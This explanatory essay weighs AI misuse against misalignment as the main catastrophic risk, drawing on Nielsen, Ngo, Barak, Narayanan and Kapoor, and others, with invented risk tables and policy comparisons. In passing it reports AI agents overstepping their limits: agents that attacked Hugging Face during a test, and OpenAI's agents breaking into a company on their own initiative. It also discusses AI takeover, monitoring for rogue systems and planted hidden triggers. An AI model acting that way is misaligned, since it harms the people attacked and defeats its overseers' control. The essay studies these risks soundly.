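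People who rank misuse first can answer that misuse might also end humanity. Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one, but superhuman AI might discover one. If it did, an AI that obeyed a malicious user could be as deadly as one that disobeyed its users. However, far fewer people want to kill everyone than want to win a war or punish an enemy.

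### If alignment is hard

A person who can't control an AI system can't rely on it to carry out a long plan. This leads to another objection, that preventing misuse doesn't help if alignment fails.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment fails and AI systems take control, and that if alignment succeeds, there is a 20% chance that someone uses obedient AI to cause an equally bad disaster. The overall chance of disaster is 36%. Either preventing all misuse or solving alignment would cut it to 20%, so the two are equally valuable. If the chance that alignment fails is 50% instead, the overall chance is 60%. Preventing all misuse would then cut it only to 50%, while solving alignment would still cut it to 20%. The objection is therefore right if alignment is hard, but it gives no reason to neglect misuse if alignment is fairly easy.

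A common reply is that misuse will probably cause serious harm before misalignment does, because someone will deliberately give each new system a destructive goal, so no system has to acquire one by mistake first. On this view, humanity must get through a period of misuse before it faces misalignment. That is a good reason to work on misuse now, but surviving an attack that kills a million people wouldn't remove the later danger. Such an attack could frighten governments into slowing AI development, or into racing one another for better defences.

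### Governments and would-be autocrats

Someone can accept that people misusing AI are the main danger and still think terrorists are the wrong people to worry about. Richard Ngo, in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, says that military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* describes war as perhaps the most concerning of the misuse scenarios that could permanently ruin humanity's future.

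Many writers are more worried that a few people will use AI to take or keep power. In the past, a ruler who wanted to persecute opponents needed thousands of officials to cooperate. Barak imagines a tax authority staffed by AI systems that would never leak, resign or blow the whistle when told to go after the government's enemies. He takes this seriously because laws that limit government power don't anticipate what AI can do, courts and legislatures have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, and a few people may have much better models than everyone else. *Alignment is not all you need* adds that if AI produces all the wealth, ordinary people lose the bargaining power they have because their work is needed.

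Using AI to seize power is in one respect a more plausible danger than bioterrorism, because a successful autocrat gains control of a country, while someone who releases a plague may die of it. States also have the money, staff and computing power that a lone attacker lacks, and they appeared in almost every category of misuse that Anthropic reported. However, no one has yet used AI to seize a country, and would-be autocrats face rivals, voters and courts that can also use it.

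This objection counts against the claim that terrorists are the main risk, but not against the claim that misuse is, under the wider definition that includes governments using their own models to persecute people. A death toll is also a poor measure of the harm done by a dictatorship, which can ruin millions of lives without killing most of its victims.

The usual safeguards offer little protection here, because a government can build its own model or demand one without filters. Some developers hope to train models that refuse to help with a power grab, but Barak doubts this will work. A model in a classified facility has little information about what is happening outside, and he doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves when to leak state secrets. He would rather give courts, legislators and journalists their own strong AI. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a person, and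 its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could safely show it more secrets.

### Ordinary defences and everyday harms

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioterrorism is a real danger, but they consider it no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. They think the best defences against misuse are the ordinary ones that work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

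Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's message tricks someone into giving up a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The crime becomes visible only when someone combines the email with a fake website and a list of targets. Training the model to refuse would block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better because they operate where the attack happens.

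This is convincing for fraud and much hacking, but less so for biology, where victims can't simply block a threat as they can a fake website. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on controlling materials and screening orders, but those defences work only if they are in place, and nearly every DNA supplier failed the test described earlier.

Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, accepts part of this. They note that tools for finding software flaws faster than any unaided person can have been free for years, and that defenders have used them to their own advantage. They still expect a difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also explain that governments neglect resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, because it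 requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while an order to a few AI companies needs only one signature.

Their case against worrying about misalignment depends on how companies adopt technology. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would fail early tests, so nobody would trust it with anything important. Events in 2026 partly support this. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, and OpenAI shelved its release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had decided whether to trust them, so a company can cause harm while still finding out whether a system is safe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, goes further and argues that superintelligent AI would change too much for the comparison with normal technology to hold.

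Narayanan and Kapoor rank lost jobs, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press above catastrophes, assuming that AI develops like earlier technologies. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because a state using AI in a war is another candidate for the main risk.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a misuse disaster that kills a million people and a 0.1% chance that misaligned AI kills all eight billion.

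| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths a year | 10,000 | 8 million |
| Chance within ten years | 9.6% | 1.0% |

Misuse is ten times as likely as misalignment and would very probably come first, but misalignment would cause 800 times as many expected deaths. Misuse would cause more expected deaths only if the chance of the misalignment disaster were below 1 in 800,000 a year. Also counting the people who would never be born after an extinction puts misalignment even further ahead.

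The example assumes that misuse never kills more than a million people, which strongly favours ranking misalignment as the larger risk. If one misuse disaster in ten killed everyone instead, misuse would also cause about eight million expected deaths a year. If one in 1,000 did, it would cause about 90,000. So the ranking depends heavily on whether Nielsen's recipe for ruin exists and how soon someone might find it.

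Misuse could still be the main risk if that means the risk where effort does the most good. A programme that halved the chance of a misuse disaster would prevent 5,000 expected deaths a year. Work on misalignment would do as much good if it cut the probability of misalignment by only a sixteenth of 1%, but nobody could measure such a small reduction, and some of the work might achieve nothing.

### Can such small probabilities carry an argument?

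The example depends on the 0.1%, and no data support it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify such a number. The first is to use past events, as insurers do to estimate the chance of a car crash, but no past event resembles a takeover by AI. The second is to use a physical model, as astronomers do to calculate the risk from large asteroids, but there is no such model of AI development. The third is personal judgement, and the judgements of well-informed people differ by a factor of 100 or more.

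A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every risk below 1%, sometimes enormously. Under one common scoring rule, an observer would need about 100 million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of telling from their scores which is better. Under another, the observer would need about a trillion. The first rule also encourages cautious forecasters to estimate high, because the penalty is infinite if they give a probability of zero to something that then happens.

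The estimate for misuse has a somewhat better basis. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that terrorist attacks have killed enough people to give analysts a trend to extend, while AI has not. But extending a trend from attacks that killed thousands to one that kills a million is still very risky, and the trend doesn't account for what new technology might make possible.

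Averages can also mislead when the possibilities span several orders of magnitude, as Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true annual risk from misalignment is 1%, and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 10 million. The average is about 0.1%, as in the table. Yet there is a 90% chance that expected deaths from misalignment are only 800 a year, far fewer than from misuse. A government trying to minimise expected deaths should still use the average, but it should also pay for research that could show which possibility is real, because the two call for very different policies.

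Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment a speculative risk because further research could show that the true risk is zero, much as more measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth.

Their criticism is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 0.1% and 1%. It doesn't show that misalignment can be ignored, because the same uncertainty means nobody can be confident that the risk is below 1 in 800,000 a year. The superforecasters were the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament, and their median estimate was a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 40 times the level at which the ranking changes. Their estimate also includes extinction through misuse, and it may be wrong. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting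 platform Metaculus, defends using probabilities alongside other tools, such as scenario planning.

The argument is much weaker if it rests on the huge death toll alone. With eight billion lives at stake, even a guessed probability of 1 in 800,000 outweighs a danger that kills thousands of people a year, and people can imagine many ways for everyone to die. Anyone who ranks misalignment first needs a reason to think its probability is well above that level. The theory of instrumental convergence and the behaviour of agents in 2026 offer such a reason, though neither provides a numerical estimate.

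### Does the division make sense?

Some researchers think misuse and misalignment can't be ranked because they can't be separated. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a businessman called Bob who buys an AI system that will plan his company's strategy and make it thrive. He does this even though he suspects that if everyone does the same, AI systems will control everything in a few hundred years. When that happens, it sounds like misalignment because the AI systems' strange aims have prevailed, but it also sounds like misuse because people like Bob knowingly chose this outcome. The makers and legislators who left the choice to Bob may simply have made a mistake.

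In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) argues against dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, with misalignment counted as an accident. He compares AI to climate change, saying that almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. A company that releases a system it knows to be risky because a competitor is about to do so fits neither category well, since "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable and "misuse" suggests a villain.

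Rob Bensinger defended the division between misuse and accidents in a comment on Krueger's post. He argued that it depends only on whether the developers intended the harm, which is a natural question to ask. If someone tries to become a dictator with AI but can't control it, Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because what the person wanted made no difference. Steven Byrnes added that newcomers tend to assume any talk of AI killing everyone must be about bad people using it, so they need a clear way to talk about the other possibility. But he agreed that the two categories don't cover every case. Two countries might each use AI to try to win a war and together wipe out humanity, even though every system obeyed and nobody intended that result.

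Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean instructing it to carry out a task, and what follows may look the same as if it had acted on its own. The technical work also overlaps. Software that monitors for rogue behaviour can also monitor for hostile users, and finding a system that is waiting to turn on its developers is much like finding one in which someone has planted a hidden trigger. He proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, regardless of whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

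Ngo is right about monitoring, but some defences work against only one of the two dangers. Banning a hostile user does not stop an agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did. Whether anyone wanted the harm therefore still matters when choosing a defence.

The critics' case is stronger against attempts to rank the risks. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways for AI to go badly wrong. In three of them somebody wants the harm, in three only the AI system is at fault, and in four a reckless person and an AI system cause it together, as in Bob's case. Misuse accounts for seven of the ten if recklessness counts as misuse, but only three if those four cases count as misalignment. *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* counts reckless deployment as misuse, so its category is much larger than one limited to people who want to cause harm.

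Barak thinks advanced AI is most likely to turn out badly through a combination of causes. In one of his scenarios, job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and keeps the best models for itself, China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. Misuse triggers the disaster here, but a war between states would cause most of the deaths.

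### When alignment helps an attacker

Work on keeping AI under human control can also increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI system nobody can control is hard to misuse, so the techniques that make it predictable and useful also make it a better tool for a criminal or dictator. They are mainly concerned with future systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work.

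In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty benefit a poisoner as much as a doctor, so only the harmlessness training guards against misuse, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Another technique changes a model's behaviour by altering the patterns of activity inside it, and whoever uses it can make the model more honest or more deceptive.

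The danger this creates depends on who has access to the model. Anyone can try to talk a chatbot out of its rules, but retraining it requires deeper access, and changing its internal activity usually requires a copy of the model. Developers have that access, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one. Governments could also force developers to use these techniques for them.

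Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inevitable. In principle, developers could align a system with everyone's interests, so that no group could use it against the rest. They could also give it goals that stay fixed when its operators change their minds. That would make long campaigns of misuse harder, but also make mistakes harder to correct. Safety researchers often want a system that people can always redirect instead, which would let a thief redirect it too.

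Their argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but does not show its size. On the invented figures, alignment work that cut the misalignment risk by a tenth would prevent 800,000 expected deaths a year. To cancel that benefit, the same work would have to raise the annual chance of a misuse disaster from 1% to 81%. But if the misalignment risk were only 1 in a million a year, a rise from 1% to 1.08% would be enough.

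Nielsen believes the harm is already large, for a different reason. Human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, and that success helped start the race to build more powerful AI. He says alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic may have made human extinction more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. This may blame alignment too much, since companies had other reasons to build better models. But it suggests that safety work inside a company can have effects its researchers didn't intend.

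Some measures should reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour making models robust, so that unusual or hostile inputs don't change how they behave. They also recommend easing competition between developers, having independent experts assess models before release, making companies liable for harm and requiring them to know who their customers are. They consider such measures more promising than technical fixes alone, because a rule that works very well against one risk seldom increases the other.

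### What each ranking would change

The choice of which danger to rank first affects some policies much more than others, as the table shows.

| Danger ranked first | Open-weight models | Main priorities | What this could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers and small groups | Restrict the riskiest | Filters, vetted users, DNA screening | Concentration of power |
| Misaligned AI | Restrict, or slow the training of stronger models | Alignment research, isolated tests, monitoring inside companies | Misuse of systems that obey better |
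| Governments and would-be autocrats | Release more widely | Limits on surveillance, strong AI for courts and the press | Attacks by individuals |
| Everyday harms | Encourage, while watching for new dangers | Competition, workers' protections, a free press | Control of a superintelligent system |

Policies for countering different bad actors conflict most sharply over open-weight models. A government worried about lone bioterrorists has good reason to restrict these models. Ngo points out that wider release may be better if hostile states are the main concern, because those states will have powerful AI whatever the rules are, and release mostly helps the people defending against them.

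The timing of safety checks would change too. A company can test a model just before release if the main danger is misuse by customers, but the checks have to start during training if the main danger is misalignment, because an agent can do damage before any customer has used it.

simeon_c (2023), in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, argues that developers who mainly fear misuse and consider themselves more responsible than their rivals have good reason to race ahead. Racing leaves less time to find out whether a system is safe, so it increases the danger from misalignment. Someone who worries more about misalignment is more likely to want a pause.

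Barak sees value in giving safety research time to catch up, but he warns that the details of a pause matter. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers. Inspectors could struggle to tell forbidden research from safety research, and the leading companies might keep their lead for good.

Some other measures are less disputed. Barak wants better methods for controlling AI, stronger cybersecurity, DNA screening and laws against AI surveillance, whichever disaster is most likely. He would also keep advanced models widely available but monitor their use, because fear of exposure may deter a foreign intelligence officer from using a model at all, while the model itself could only refuse requests.

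Narayanan and Kapoor also support DNA screening and stronger cybersecurity, and they accept that restrictions on models can give defenders a little time. They want governments to use that time to improve defences, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A rule that delays a dangerous model by six months will do little for biosecurity if DNA suppliers still aren't screening their orders when the model comes out.
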